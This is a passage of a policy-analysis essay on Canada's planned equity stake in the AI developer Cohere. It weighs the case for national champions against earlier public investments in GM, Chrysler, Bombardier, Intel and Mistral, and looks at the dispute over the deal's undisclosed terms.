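A national champion differs from a state-owned company, which may have no foreign rivals. Canada Post, for example, belongs entirely to the federal government and exists to deliver mail to Canadians. A champion usually remains in private hands, and the government may own a small part of it or none. A rescue has a different aim. Canada and Ontario took shares in General Motors in 2009 to keep the failing carmaker and its suppliers in business. A company that merely wins public contracts is a supplier, and the government can switch to another one that offers a better price or quality.

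Airbus is the usual example of a champion. European governments backed it from 1970 because none of their aircraft makers could match Boeing alone.

A government investment can be both support for a national champion and a rescue. The United States government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, partly to have an American company at the front of the industry and partly because Intel was in trouble. Backing a champion can also lead to a rescue later. If Cohere ran short of money in 2029, ministers who had called it a champion would find it awkward to let it fail. Cohere's managers and lenders know this and might take larger risks as a result.

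### Why size might matter

Champagne told the Ottawa audience that "scale matters" in some strategic industries, that the government had to help build global champions, and that he expected the state to be more involved. His argument works only if a company's survival depends on its size, private investors won't supply enough money for a company to grow large enough in Canada, and officials can tell which company to back.

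Size matters in AI because training a model costs the same however many customers use it. Suppose a competitive model costs US$200 million to train. That would take half of Cohere's estimated recurring revenue of US$400 million, but only 5% of the revenue of a rival that sells ten times as much. The rival can charge less or train a better model next time.

In the 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how a government could sometimes use this kind of cost to its country's advantage. Suppose, for example, that a Canadian company and a foreign one are each deciding whether to build a new aircraft. A company that builds alone earns C$100 million, but if both build, each loses C$5 million. If the Canadian government promises the Canadian company a C$10 million subsidy, that company makes at least C$5 million whatever its rival does, so it will certainly build. The rival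 can see this, expects to lose money and stays out, so Canada gains C$100 million in profit for a C$10 million subsidy.

The result depends on the rival giving up, but Canada's investment won't persuade Anthropic or Google to leave the market for business software. Cohere competes with many developers, some of them backed by other governments, and its entire C$7 billion funding round would cover Anthropic's operating costs for less than a month. The calculation also assumes a subsidy, whereas the Prime Minister of Canada describes the investment in Cohere as commercial.

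A more modest version of Champagne's claim is easier to believe. A developer might need a certain minimum size to keep training decent models and supporting its customers, even if it never catches the leaders. Cohere may be near that minimum, in which case C$7 billion would make a real difference. But Cohere would then only be surviving in part of the market, which is less than "champion" suggests.

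### Chambers and the missing capital

Adam Chambers, the Conservative MP who asked what gap Ottawa was trying to fill, told McIntyre that he welcomed Cohere's growth but did not see why the company needed the government "on the cap table" (its list of shareholders) to succeed. If the terms were good for investors, he reasoned, they should have attracted enough private money. If they were not, it is hard to see why taxpayers should accept them. Chambers said he would not judge the deal until the government disclosed more about it.

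Canada has enough money for an investment of this size. The Canada Pension Plan's investment manager alone holds more than C$700 billion, and C$1.6 billion is less than a quarter of one percent of that. Yet Cohere named no large pension fund among its Series E investors in October, although the federal pension manager PSP had joined the previous year's round. The funds may have thought the price too high, invested without being named, or already owned as much of Cohere as they wanted.

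The government argues that growing companies struggle to raise large sums in Canada. The Logic (2026) obtained a version of the June AI strategy that described a "scaleup capital gap", a shortage of money for companies that have outgrown their first investors but are still too young to finance themselves. BetaKit reported that Canadian venture capital firms have worried privately about competing with American firms, which dominate later rounds. AI Minister Evan Solomon was more specific in the summer, saying that there was "often a lack of a lead investor" and that the government could play that role (Cole, 2026, *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds*).

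Lead investors matter because they study a company closely, and others often invest on the strength of that work. But Cohere already had one, Schwarz Group, so the federal money didn't fill the gap Solomon described.

A better answer to Chambers is that private investors would have funded Cohere, but more of them would have been foreign, so the government filled a gap in Canadian ownership. Solomon came close to this argument on October 29 when he said that the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*). However, a stake of about 4.5% is too small for control.

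The other answer is that a strong Cohere benefits Canada in ways that earn shareholders nothing. A pension fund's job is to pay pensions, so it has no reason to value a hospital's independence from American suppliers, and it could sensibly turn down an investment that was good for the country. I find this the most convincing defence of public money, but it is an argument for accepting a lower return than private investors would. That is hard to reconcile with the government's claim to be investing commercially.

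The size of the round is only weak evidence of which answer is right. Cohere's target grew from a reported maximum of US$3 billion in September to about US$5 billion in late October, and the group of investors widened. The prospect of federal money may have drawn in other investors, which would support the government's case. Or demand may have been strong enough that Cohere didn't need federal money, as Chambers suspects.

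### Would a stake have kept Taalas and Tenstorrent?

Solomon argues for national champions mostly because companies leave Canada. In an interview on *The BetaKit Podcast*, which Riehl (2026) reported in *Q&A*, he complained that Canada plants the seed and grows the plant, and then "someone else harvests it", taking the intellectual property and the headquarters. BetaKit had asked him about Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies that the engineer Ljubisa Bajic co-founded in Toronto.

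Taalas designs chips around particular AI models, while most chip makers sell processors that can run any model. The American chip maker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in the summer of 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to The Peak. AMD had bought another Toronto-area chip company, ATI, 20 years earlier. BetaKit described ATI as the kind of company that could have anchored a Canadian AI hardware industry, and listed more recent losses, including Untether AI, Hyperlume and CentML.

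Nobody bought Tenstorrent, but it moved its headquarters to the United States without announcing it. Hemmadi reported the move from company documents in *Tenstorrent quietly relocates to the U.S. as AI chip race heats up*. BetaKit dated the move to November 2024, and The Peak puts it in 2023. The later date better fits Tenstorrent's explanation that one motive was a limit on how much of the company a major investor in its US$700 million funding round could own.

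A federal investment might have helped keep Tenstorrent in Canada. The sum now set aside for Cohere would have covered Tenstorrent's whole US$700 million round (about C$980 million), and the government could have asked for a Canadian headquarters in return. A small stake would have helped much less, because Tenstorrent would still have needed the other investor and faced the ownership limit.

Taalas is a harder case for Solomon. Start-ups' shareholder agreements commonly let a majority that wants to sell the company force the rest to sell too. A government with 5% of Taalas would probably have received its share of AMD's money but been unable to stop the sale. An earlier investment might have made the founders less willing to sell, but how much less depends on the price AMD offered.

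The same problem could arise at Cohere. Suppose an American company offered twice the Series E price. The government's shares would be worth C$3.2 billion, and a purely commercial investor would gladly sell. A government that wanted to keep its champion would have to turn down a profit of C$1.6 billion and find a legal way to stop the other shareholders from accepting.

A foreign takeover does not always close a company's Canadian offices. AMD still employs engineers in Markham, Ontario, where ATI had its headquarters. Solomon said in the podcast interview that it was "great" if a company continued to invest, hire and do business in Canada. By that standard, the sale of Taalas might turn out reasonably well, but decisions about its technology, and any profit from it, would still move to California.

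Tenstorrent, which left for the sake of one investor, has since lobbied the Canadian government for sovereign AI contracts, according to a report by The Logic that BetaKit raised with Solomon. This suggests that Ottawa has some influence as a buyer even over companies it failed to keep.

### Whether officials can choose

Even if Canada needs a champion, officials may choose the wrong one. After Industry Minister Mélanie Joly promised in 2025 to build Cohere, Soltys said that governments are "generally bad at picking winners".

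One reason to expect this is that officials seldom know as much about a company as investors who specialise in its industry. Officials also don't lose their own money if they are wrong. They hear most from companies that are good at lobbying, which is a different skill from building software. Ministers who have publicly praised a company will also find it embarrassing to stop funding it.

Professional investors often choose badly too, but they protect themselves by making many investments. Suppose each start-up has a 10% chance of returning 20 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. An investor could put C$80 million into each of 20 such companies, or C$1.6 billion into one. On average, either plan doubles the money. But the chance of at least one success, enough to recover the full C$1.6 billion, is 88% with 20 independent investments and 10% with one.

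Cohere is much safer than the start-ups in this example because it has large customers and fast-growing sales. The example still shows why one big investment is riskier than many small ones, even if the official choosing them is equally skilled in both cases.

The government's best reply is that Cohere was easy to identify. Private investors had been funding the company since 2021, and with other Canadian AI companies sold or gone, BetaKit called it the country's "lone foundational AI hope". Solomon made a similar point when Conservative MP Michael Cooper challenged him over the earlier C$240 million award. Like Carney, he said only four countries had large language model companies, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. More than four countries have them, but Cohere had no close rival in Canada as a developer of large language models for business.

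That answers the question of which company to back. Officials still had to decide whether to back a language model company rather than a maker of chips, robots or medical software, and how much to pay. Having only one candidate makes these decisions harder, because a government that has announced it wants a champion is poorly placed to refuse the price.

Other critics doubt that the government should be making such choices. Lucy Hargreaves, who runs the technology think tank Build Canada, said in June that the AI strategy was making the government "the venture capitalist" when it should be freeing private money to back Canadian companies (Scott, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*). Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology firms, worried about "discretionary calls" and said government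 stakes could create "strange and counterproductive incentives".

If public money goes to companies that ministers consider strategic, founders would have an incentive to spend more time persuading ministers that their companies are strategic. A tax break with published rules would weaken that incentive, because eligibility would depend less on ministers' judgment.

### The cost to other Canadian companies

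Helping one company can hurt others that compete with it for workers. Many of the people qualified for the 1,000 technical jobs that Cohere has promised already work for other Canadian firms. If Cohere filled 400 of those jobs with engineers from Canadian start-ups that could not replace them, Canada would gain only 600 technical jobs. Start-ups that kept their staff might have to pay them more.

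Customers might also favour Cohere over smaller Canadian competitors. A provincial ministry, for example, might choose the company that the Prime Minister has endorsed, if only because nobody would blame the ministry for doing so. Investors might avoid start-ups that compete with Cohere because it has C$7 billion and a federal shareholder.

Other firms also benefit. Large technology companies train engineers who later start businesses, and Cohere could buy some smaller firms or their services. Start-ups that build on Cohere's models gain if those models improve. The damage would fall mainly on companies that sell similar products or recruit the same specialists, and nobody seems to have measured it yet.

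The November 5 budget includes help for companies that ministers have not selected. Its new Canada Growth Incentive gives a tax break to entrepreneurs and investors, who had asked for an answer to an American program, according to *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026). The American program lets founders and early investors pay little or no federal tax on gains from selling shares in qualifying small companies if they have held the shares for several years.

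The budget also includes a "Productivity Mega Deduction" for business investment. Solomon told BetaKit that it brings Canada's marginal effective tax rate down to 6.4%. This rate measures how much tax reduces the return on a new investment, so if a new machine earned a return of C$100 before tax, tax would take about C$6.40 of it.

These measures let investors choose the companies, which answers much of Carbonneau's objection. But they also give money to firms that would have stayed in Canada anyway, and they cannot raise several billion dollars for one company quickly. A tax break on share sales could encourage founders to sell, including to a buyer like AMD, unless its rules exclude foreign takeovers. Tax breaks therefore serve a different purpose from the Cohere stake, and the government has chosen to try both.

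### What comes after Cohere

Solomon told McLauchlan that the government would take shares in other technology companies after Cohere. Two funds are to do most of the investing.

The Canadian Tech Growth Fund is the smaller of the two, with C$500 million for promising AI companies. Solomon said it would take stakes in small and medium-sized firms to help them grow and "crowd in capital". It may lend money as well as buy shares, and he told BetaKit that this would allow some safeguards for taxpayers.

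The larger fund is the Canada Strong Fund, a planned C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund. In June, The Deep Dive's *Carney Government’s National AI Strategy to Launch Startup Fund* reported, citing a source quoted by The Globe and Mail, that Ottawa intended to use it for bigger investments in "national champions". The fund will also invest in infrastructure and other large projects, so AI companies can expect only part of the money.

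The table compares these funds with the Cohere investment and some other recent federal commitments. The C$675 million is for later-stage companies under an October plan described in *Ottawa moves to strengthen venture and growth capital investment in Canada* (Kervin, 2026). The figures for the mining company Teck Resources and the quantum computing company Xanadu come from McLauchlan.

| Commitment | Amount | Compared with Cohere's maximum |
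|---|---|---|
| Canada Strong Fund | C$25 billion | 15.6 times |
| Cohere shares | Up to C$1.6 billion | |
| Later-stage companies, October plan | C$675 million | 42% |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | C$500 million | 31% |
| Teck Resources shares, planned | C$400 million | 25% |
| Xanadu, repayable funding | Nearly C$200 million | About 12% |

Cohere alone could thus receive more than three times as much as all the companies that the Tech Growth Fund will support. Scott similarly noted in November that the Cohere commitment nearly equalled what the government had recently promised to the whole Canadian venture capital industry. These are the best figures other AI companies could cite to argue that Cohere is crowding them out.

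The Cohere investment looks much less extreme when compared with the C$25 billion Canada Strong Fund. C$1.6 billion would be 6.4% of the fund, a large but not reckless holding. The fund is also meant to have the independence that critics of political investment choices want. The Government of Canada's *Canada Strong Fund* (2026) describes a professionally run Crown corporation that will invest alongside private capital and seek commercial returns.

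But the government announced the Cohere deal before that organisation had a chief executive. Eleven days later, on November 9, Carney appointed Karen Karniol-Tambour, co-chief investment officer of the American investment firm Bridgewater Associates, as the first (BNN Bloomberg, *Carney names first CEO of Canada's sovereign wealth fund*, 2026). Ministers therefore chose the first big champion while the fund intended for such companies was still being set up.

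The budget sets out a federal contribution of C$25 billion to the sovereign fund over three years, according to EconoTimes' *Canada Names Bridgewater Co-Chief to Lead Its C$25 Billion Sovereign Fund* (2026). Sovereign wealth funds often invest a surplus, as Norway does with its oil money. Canada will in effect borrow what it puts in, as it will for the Cohere shares. At the same illustrative interest rate of 3.5%, the fund would have to earn more than C$875 million a year on the full C$25 billion to cover the interest cost and leave taxpayers ahead.

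Canadians will also be able to invest their own savings through Canada Strong Notes, planned for early 2027. *Canada Strong Notes* (Bednar, 2026) compares them to a bank deposit whose return depends partly on the stock market. Buyers are to receive regular interest, a chance to share in the fund's gains and protection for the money they put in. If the fund does badly, either taxpayers cover the loss or note holders have already given up some of their return to insure against it. *Canada Strong Notes will put economic nationalism to the test* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported on December 2 that questions remained about whether the notes made financial sense.

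Champagne wants the public to see these investments as a series. He told the Ottawa audience that Canadians should be proud to support the fund's investments, just as with the one in Cohere. If Cohere does badly, that comparison would make the later investments harder to defend.

Jim Balsillie co-founded the Council of Canadian Innovators and was co-chief executive of Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry and once a Canadian champion itself. In Riehl's paraphrase, he argued in a National Post column by John Ivison that the Cohere deal undermines the imperative for strategic government investments. Unlike Hargreaves, he appears to accept that governments should make such investments and to object only to this one. To answer him, ministers would have to show that Cohere was a good choice on good terms, not just that Canada needs champions, and the terms are still secret.

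## How earlier public stakes turned out

Champagne defended the Cohere investment partly by pointing to earlier ones. "We've done it before," he said of backing companies in strategic industries, according to Riehl. Canadian governments have bought into large businesses, including two carmakers in 2009 and an aircraft program in 2016. All three survived, but taxpayers lost money on the carmakers and have yet to make any on the aircraft. Other governments' stakes in the American chip maker Intel and the French AI developer Mistral have done much better on paper.

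These cases resemble the Cohere deal to different degrees.

| Investment | Purpose | Public share at the start | Easy to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2009 | Rescue | 11.7% (Canada and Ontario) | Yes, once GM listed in 2010 |
| Chrysler, 2009 | Rescue | About 2% | No |
| Bombardier's C Series, 2016 | Rescue of a new product | 49.5% (Quebec) | No |
| Intel, 2025 | Part rescue, part growth | About 10% | Yes |
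| Mistral, from 2023 | Growth | Unpublished minority | No |
| Cohere, planned | Growth | About 4.5% | No, unless Cohere lists |

### General Motors and Chrysler

By the end of 2008, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were running out of cash, and the United States had agreed to support them. Canada and Ontario joined in because they feared that a collapse would spread to the other carmakers in Canada, which relied on many of the same parts suppliers. The two governments lent C$13.7 billion, two thirds of it federal, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Support to the Automotive Sector* (2014). Most of the loans to GM then became shares, which a subsidiary of CDEV held.

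The Department of Finance expected to lose most of the money it had put into GM. It valued the new shares at C$3.2 billion, which was C$6.6 billion less than the loans they replaced. The federal government immediately recorded its two-thirds share of that loss, C$4.4 billion, as an expense.

GM recovered, but its share price swung widely. Canada Development Investment Corporation's *Second Quarter Report* (2015) shows the same 140 million shares worth C$4.7 billion at the end of 2010, C$2.9 billion a year later and C$4.9 billion in June 2013. The drop in 2011 was larger than the whole planned investment in Cohere. The governments sold their shares in several steps, and Ottawa sold its last 73.4 million in April 2015 for C$3.25 billion.

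CDEV recorded a gain of C$2.1 billion on that final sale, even though taxpayers had lost money on the rescue as a whole. It had valued the shares on its books at about C$15 each, in line with the pessimistic 2009 estimate and far below what the governments had lent to get them. If CDEV wrote down its Cohere shares and sold them after a partial recovery, a future minister could likewise announce a gain on an investment that had lost money overall.

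The most detailed estimate of the overall loss comes from Milke (2015), in *How much did the 2009 automotive bailout cost taxpayers?*, a paper for the Canadian Taxpayers Federation, which campaigns for lower taxes. Milke found that the two governments had recovered C$10 billion and lost C$3.7 billion. The loss looks too high, because the listed sales cover only about 138 million of the 175 million ordinary GM shares. CDEV had handed over the other 36.7 million in December 2014. They were exactly a third of the shares then left, which was Ontario's portion, and Ontario sold them early the next year. They were worth about C$1.4 billion when CDEV transferred them. Adding that amount to Milke's figures gives this result:

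| | Lent in 2009 | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | C$10.8 billion | C$9.4 billion | C$1.4 billion |
| Chrysler | C$2.9 billion | C$2.0 billion | C$0.9 billion |
| Total | C$13.7 billion | C$11.4 billion | C$2.3 billion |

The governments thus lost about 17% of the money, or somewhat more after inflation and their own borrowing costs.

They lost proportionally more on Chrysler, where most of the money remained as loans. One loan of C$1.3 billion went to the old Chrysler company, which was left with its debts after the bankruptcy. In return, the government received about 2% of the new company, which it sold to Fiat for C$132 million. The rest of the loan was always unlikely to be repaid. In 2018 the government wrote off C$2.6 billion, according to paNOW's *Liberals write off $6.3 billion in loans, including $2.6 billion to automaker*. That amount was the same loan plus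 years of unpaid interest, so adding it to the C$2.3 billion would count the loss twice.

### Oshawa after the promises ran out

The government hoped to save an estimated 52,000 jobs by rescuing Chrysler, according to paNOW. The C$0.9 billion loss on the rescue is about C$17,000 per job. That would be cheap if all the jobs would otherwise have disappeared for good, but other carmakers would probably have expanded and hired some of the workers. GM and Chrysler themselves employed 20,900 people in Canada in 2008 and 19,000 in 2015.

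In return for public support, GM Canada promised minimum levels of production, capital spending and research until December 2016. At the time of the Auditor General's 2014 audit, officials had checked the company's reports and considered the promises met. *Trouble in Canada's Motor City* (2016), a press article from the final months of the agreement, also reported that GM had kept its promises.

Less than two years after the promises expired, GM announced that it would wind down its operations in Oshawa, Ontario, by the end of 2019. About 2,600 unionized workers and 340 other staff would lose their jobs, according to Manufacturing Automation's *GM reaffirms plans to close Oshawa plant*. The federal industry minister said he was "deeply disappointed".

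The Global News commentary *Oshawa GM plant did not need to close* argued that the governments might have saved the plant if they had kept their shares. This is doubtful, because the last federal block was about 4.6% of GM's roughly 1.6 billion shares in 2015, which is too few votes to stop a closure. The planned stake in Cohere is almost the same percentage. A longer agreement on production would have given Ottawa more influence over GM than the shares did.

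GM restarted production at Oshawa in 2021 and now plans to invest about C$1.4 billion there and in St. Catharines over three years, according to GM Canada's *Community Update* (2026). Its Ingersoll plant, however, is idle. In August, the autoworkers' union Unifor (2026) announced contracts covering just over 4,600 members, including those on layoff. GM Canada had about 12,500 employees in 2008, but that figure includes non-union staff.

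GM's example suggests that Cohere could meet all its 2030 targets and then move work abroad, whether or not Ottawa still owned shares. Cohere's engineers are also easier to move than a car plant.

The Auditor General was more critical of how officials had tracked the money. They had no documents showing how GM used more than C$528 million of one loan, and they never required final restructuring plans for the Canadian operations. No single body reported on the whole rescue, so the auditors could not piece together what the governments had spent, achieved and lost. Output was easier to monitor than spending, and the same will probably be true of Cohere, because federal money can't be traced to particular expenses once it is mixed with the company's other funds.

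When Canada sold its last GM shares, Finance Minister Joe Oliver said the investment "was always meant to be temporary", according to IndustryWeek's *Canada Sells Remaining Interest in GM* (2015). A government can end a rescue once the company is healthy. But Ottawa wants a stake in Cohere partly to protect digital sovereignty, which would still be a concern if Cohere became profitable, so ministers may find it harder to decide when to sell.

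### Bombardier's C Series

The aircraft maker Bombardier nearly ran out of money while developing the C Series, a passenger jet that was years late and far over budget. In October 2015, Quebec agreed to pay US$1 billion, then about C$1.3 billion, for 49.5% of a new partnership that would own the program. Bombardier promised to keep the program's headquarters, production and research in Quebec for 20 years.

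Quebec paid in two instalments in 2016. The next year Boeing complained to the United States government that public subsidies had allowed Bombardier to sell the jet too cheaply to an American airline, and the Commerce Department proposed import duties of almost 300%. Bombardier then agreed to give Airbus just over half of the partnership for no cash. It needed Airbus's sales network and bargaining power with suppliers, and Airbus could build the jet in Alabama to get around the duties. An American trade tribunal rejected the duties three months after the deal was signed.

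Quebec's share of the program fell to about 16% when Airbus joined. It rose to 25% when Bombardier left in 2020, but by 2022 Quebec had written its original US$1 billion investment down to zero. It then put in another US$300 million, and about US$400 million more in 2024, to help pay for higher production and keep its share at 25%. Its investment now totals about US$1.7 billion. How much it gets back will depend on the value of its shares when Airbus buys them, which may not happen until the 2030s.

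The industrial results are much better. The jet, now called the A220, is still built in Mirabel, near Montreal. On the day Carney announced the Cohere investment, Airbus announced new spending at Mirabel to raise A220 production to 13 a month by 2028 and hire several hundred people a year, according to Executive Digest's *Airbus anuncia novos investimentos no Canadá para aumentar produção do A220* (2026). Airbus had earlier hoped to build 14 a month by 2026. Without Quebec's money in 2016, the program might not have lasted long enough to interest Airbus.

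Quebec kept the factory but lost most of its influence over the program, and control passed to a European company. A similar outcome at Cohere would keep engineers in Toronto but defeat the aim of digital sovereignty.

The C Series also shows how one investment leads to another. Once Quebec owned a large part of the program, refusing more money would have put the jobs and its first US$1 billion at risk. In July 2026 the province was open to investing yet again, in a longer version of the jet, according to Le Journal de Joliette's *Québec ouvert à réinvestir dans l'aventure des avions A220 d'Airbus* (2026). Ottawa should face less pressure to reinvest, because it would own a much smaller part of Cohere, alongside investors who could fund the next round themselves.

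Cohere is unlikely to face one of the C Series' problems, a US anti-subsidy case. Anti-subsidy duties apply to imported goods, so an American competitor would have to persuade Washington to act against Cohere's software in some other way.

### Intel and the price of a stake

In August 2025 the United States government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for US$8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants it had already awarded Intel to build chip factories and make secure chips for the military. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

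The US government's price for its Intel stake was US$20.47 a share, when the market price was almost US$25. By the end of 2025, Intel was trading at about US$37, so the full stake of 433 million shares was worth around US$16 billion, a paper profit of about 80%. There is no sign that Ottawa is getting a similar discount on its Cohere shares.

In return for its shares, Washington gave up some of its control over Intel. Intel's earlier grants had come with construction milestones, a right to reclaim money and a share of unexpectedly high profits, but the new deal removed many of these conditions. Intel had already delayed its large factory project in Ohio into the 2030s and was cutting thousands of jobs. The shares could do well even if the original grants produce no new factory. Ottawa took the opposite approach, asking Cohere for jobs and computing as well as shares.

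### Mistral and the value of arriving early

Mistral, which also sells language models to customers wary of American suppliers, is the closest match to Cohere. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, holds shares in Mistral. It joined the company's first funding round in June 2023, when Mistral was weeks old, and has taken part in later rounds.

Investors valued Mistral at about €240 million in that first round and at €11.7 billion in September 2025. The share price rose less than the valuation because later rounds created new shares. After a rough adjustment for this dilution, the increase is about 30 times. Bpifrance has not turned most of that gain into cash, and it does not seem to have published the size of its stake, so outsiders cannot calculate its total profit.

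That return is little guide to what Ottawa can expect. Bpifrance bought a small stake when Mistral had no product, at a price that reflected the risk. Ottawa is investing seven years after Cohere was founded, at a valuation of about 50 times its recurring revenue. For the C$1.6 billion to grow 30-fold without further dilution, Cohere would have to be worth more than C$1 trillion. Bpifrance's role is closer to that of the Business Development Bank of Canada, which invested in Cohere in 2025, when the company was worth about a third of what it is now.

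### Research on public venture capital

A few famous cases can mislead, because people remember the disasters and the triumphs. Economists have tried to get a more representative picture by comparing thousands of companies. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015), by James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann, is one of the largest of these comparisons. It covers more than 20,000 companies in 25 countries that raised venture capital in the 2000s.

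The three economists sorted companies by whether their money came from private investors, government-supported ones or both. They compared how much each group raised and how many of its companies went public or were sold, the usual signs of success in venture capital. Companies with both kinds of investor raised more than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-supported ones. They were also more likely to go public or be sold, largely because they had more money to spend. Countries and periods with more public venture capital had more venture capital overall, which suggests that public money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it.

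This seems encouraging for Cohere, whose round includes both public and private investors, but better companies may simply attract both. Suppose there are 100 strong start-ups, of which 40% succeed, and 100 weak ones, of which 10% succeed. All have private investors, and public money makes no difference. If a public fund joins 60 of the strong companies and 20 of the weak ones, 33% of its companies will succeed, compared with 20% of the rest. The fund will look useful even though all it did was pick more strong companies than weak ones. Selection can also make public money look worse than it is. Companies with only public backers may be those that private investors turned down, so they might have done badly whoever funded them.

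An earlier version of the study, from 2010, tried to remove this problem with a statistical method that uses differences in companies' access to public money and assumes they are unrelated to the companies' quality. It concluded that selection did not explain the results, but that conclusion depends on the assumption, which is hard to prove.

The 2010 version also found that companies did best when public money made up a moderate part of their funding, and worse than privately funded ones when it made up a large part. The new federal money would be at most about a sixth of everything Cohere has raised, including the full Series E, which sounds moderate. Two other findings are less favourable. The benefit appeared only with funds that governments supported but did not own outright, and the state owns all of CDEV. The companies with heavy public funding did worst when private venture capital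 was plentiful, as it has been for AI companies in 2026.

*Government, venture capital and the growth of European high-tech entrepreneurial firms* (2014), by Luca Grilli and Samuele Murtinu, is a study of young technology companies in seven European countries. Public investment alone had a negligible effect on sales growth. Joint public and private investment had a positive effect, but only when a private investor led. Cohere's round meets that condition because Schwarz is leading it. Schwarz's lead would be less reassuring if the federal commitment had persuaded it and the other investors to accept a price they would otherwise have refused.

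Both studies mostly cover small, young companies, few of which had a valuation near Cohere's C$35.7 billion. The studies also define success differently than Canadian ministers do. Brander and his colleagues would have counted AMD's agreement to buy Taalas as a good outcome because investors got their money out, but Solomon cited the sale as a loss to Canada.

### What Ottawa should expect

Judging by the Canadian cases, Cohere will probably keep its measurable promises as long as its business does well, and make decisions on commercial grounds once those promises expire. The cases also suggest that Ottawa could recover much of its money even if the investment disappoints, as it did with GM. But GM had factories, brands and publicly traded shares. There may be little left to sell if Cohere's models fall behind and its engineers leave.

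If private investors again supply most of the money in Cohere's next funding round, and at a higher price, the federal stake will look more like France's investment in Mistral. It will look more like the public investment in the C Series if they hold back and Ottawa has to fill the gap.

None of these cases can show whether a small public stake makes a country less dependent on foreign AI. France has not yet had to rely on its shares in Mistral during a dispute with another government, and neither Canada's stake in GM nor Quebec's in the C Series was meant to reduce that dependence.

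## The dispute over the undisclosed terms

GM's history suggests that Ottawa's influence over Cohere will depend more on the written agreement than on the size of the stake. As of early December 2026, the government had not published the agreement. Carney said on October 29 that Cohere would stay Canadian under its terms, Karadeglija reported. But Cohere had said in April that it would be "anchored in" both Germany and Canada after merging with Aleph Alpha, so the meaning of Carney's assurance depends on how the agreement defines "Canadian".

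### What is public and what is not

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to C$1.6 billion, in stages | The amount paid so far, and the number, dates and conditions of the stages |
| Ownership | The round's target and valuation, which imply about 4.5% | The percentage, the price per share and the class of share |
| Influence | Nothing specific | Voting rights, any board seat and any veto |
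| Promises | Five commitments, two with targets for 2030 | How Cohere counts jobs and spending, and the penalty for falling short |
| Exit | Nothing | When the government can sell, and what happens if someone buys Cohere |
| Holder of the shares | CDEV negotiated the deal | Whether CDEV or another body will own them |

More is public about the C$240 million that Cohere received for computing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes that award as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution", so Cohere may have to repay some of it, under conditions that the entry doesn't give. Federal departments have to publish basic facts about each grant or contribution above C$25,000. This rule doesn't cover share purchases, so the government can make a much larger payment to the same company without publishing an entry.

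Anyone can read the agreement behind the United States government's stake in Intel, because Intel is publicly traded and had to file it with the securities regulator. The agreement includes the price, the government's promise about how it will vote its shares, and the government's right to buy another 5% of Intel at US$20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. Cohere is private, so it doesn't have to file its agreement with Canada.

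### The questions of November 2026

Within four days of Carney's announcement, the Conservative AI critic, Leslyn Lewis, asked on X how much of Cohere Canadians would own and what say they would have in its direction. Lewis also asked what guaranteed that the company's technology and operations would stay in Canada, according to McIntyre. The published commitments don't fully guarantee this, because none of them requires Cohere to keep its patents or model parameters in a Canadian company. Lewis said that Conservatives would press for "clear terms, measurable benefits and accountability for every taxpayer dollar".

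Adam Chambers, who had questioned why Cohere needed public money, declined to call the deal good or bad until the government said what the money would secure. That was reasonable. If Cohere were sold at its 2025 value, for example, the government could get back all C$1.6 billion or only about C$440 million, depending on the class of share it had bought.

McIntyre asked CDEV for the terms, and it declined to disclose them.

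Scott wrote on November 2 that venture capital investors, too, still had "lots of questions" about the milestones Cohere must hit and the control the deal gives the government. These investors read investment agreements for a living, so the published facts are evidently not enough for even experts to judge the deal. The technology leaders who had celebrated it could not judge it either, unless they had seen unpublished information.

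Ministers mostly defended the purpose of the investment. On the day McIntyre reported CDEV's refusal, Champagne presented the investment as an example to repeat. Riehl noted the next day that some industry experts were questioning its "opaque terms". Of the ministers, Solomon came closest to answering Lewis's question about influence when he said Canadians would have "a seat at the table", which could mean a seat on Cohere's board or be a figure of speech.

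Later in November, Soltys asked Solomon on *The BetaKit Podcast* how much Canadians could expect to know about their growing portfolio of technology companies. No further terms seem to have become public since.

### The case for keeping the terms secret

Private companies rarely publish their investment agreements. In the same week as the Cohere deal, the Toronto financial technology company Wealthsimple announced financing of up to C$425 million at a post-money valuation of C$13.8 billion, according to Scott. Such announcements usually give the amount and valuation but omit most of the investors' rights. By that standard, the level of disclosure by Cohere and the government was normal.

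The round is also still open, as Cohere announced only an initial close in October. Secrecy does little to influence prospective investors and mainly keeps the terms from competitors, customers and voters. Anyone about to put tens of millions of dollars into Cohere would insist on reading the shareholder agreement first, under a promise of confidentiality. They would then learn of any discount or veto Ottawa had, and might ask for the same or offer less.

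Cohere's other investors (Trinh cited a count of more than 60) also have a claim to privacy, and some may have contracts that protect the details of their holdings. This is a good reason not to publish what Nvidia paid, but a weaker reason to withhold the federal percentage, because that figure would reveal almost nothing about other investors' stakes.

The most durable argument for keeping the terms secret is that publishing them could make the government's next deals more expensive. Solomon has said there will be more, and the next company will want whatever Cohere got. Ottawa had this problem with battery factories. In April 2023 it disclosed that a Volkswagen plant in Ontario could receive up to about C$13 billion in production subsidies. The next month Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, stopped work on part of its battery plant in Windsor, and by July it had secured subsidies worth up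 to C$15 billion. Stellantis accused Ottawa of failing to deliver what it had already agreed to, so the company might have demanded more money even if the Volkswagen terms had been secret, but publishing them can't have reduced the subsidy.

Publishing the terms can also help the government in later negotiations. If Cohere accepted tough terms, such as a veto over moving its headquarters, officials could present them to the next company as standard conditions for federal money. Whether secrecy helps or hurts in those negotiations depends on how good a deal the government got, which the public cannot judge.

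### The case for publishing them

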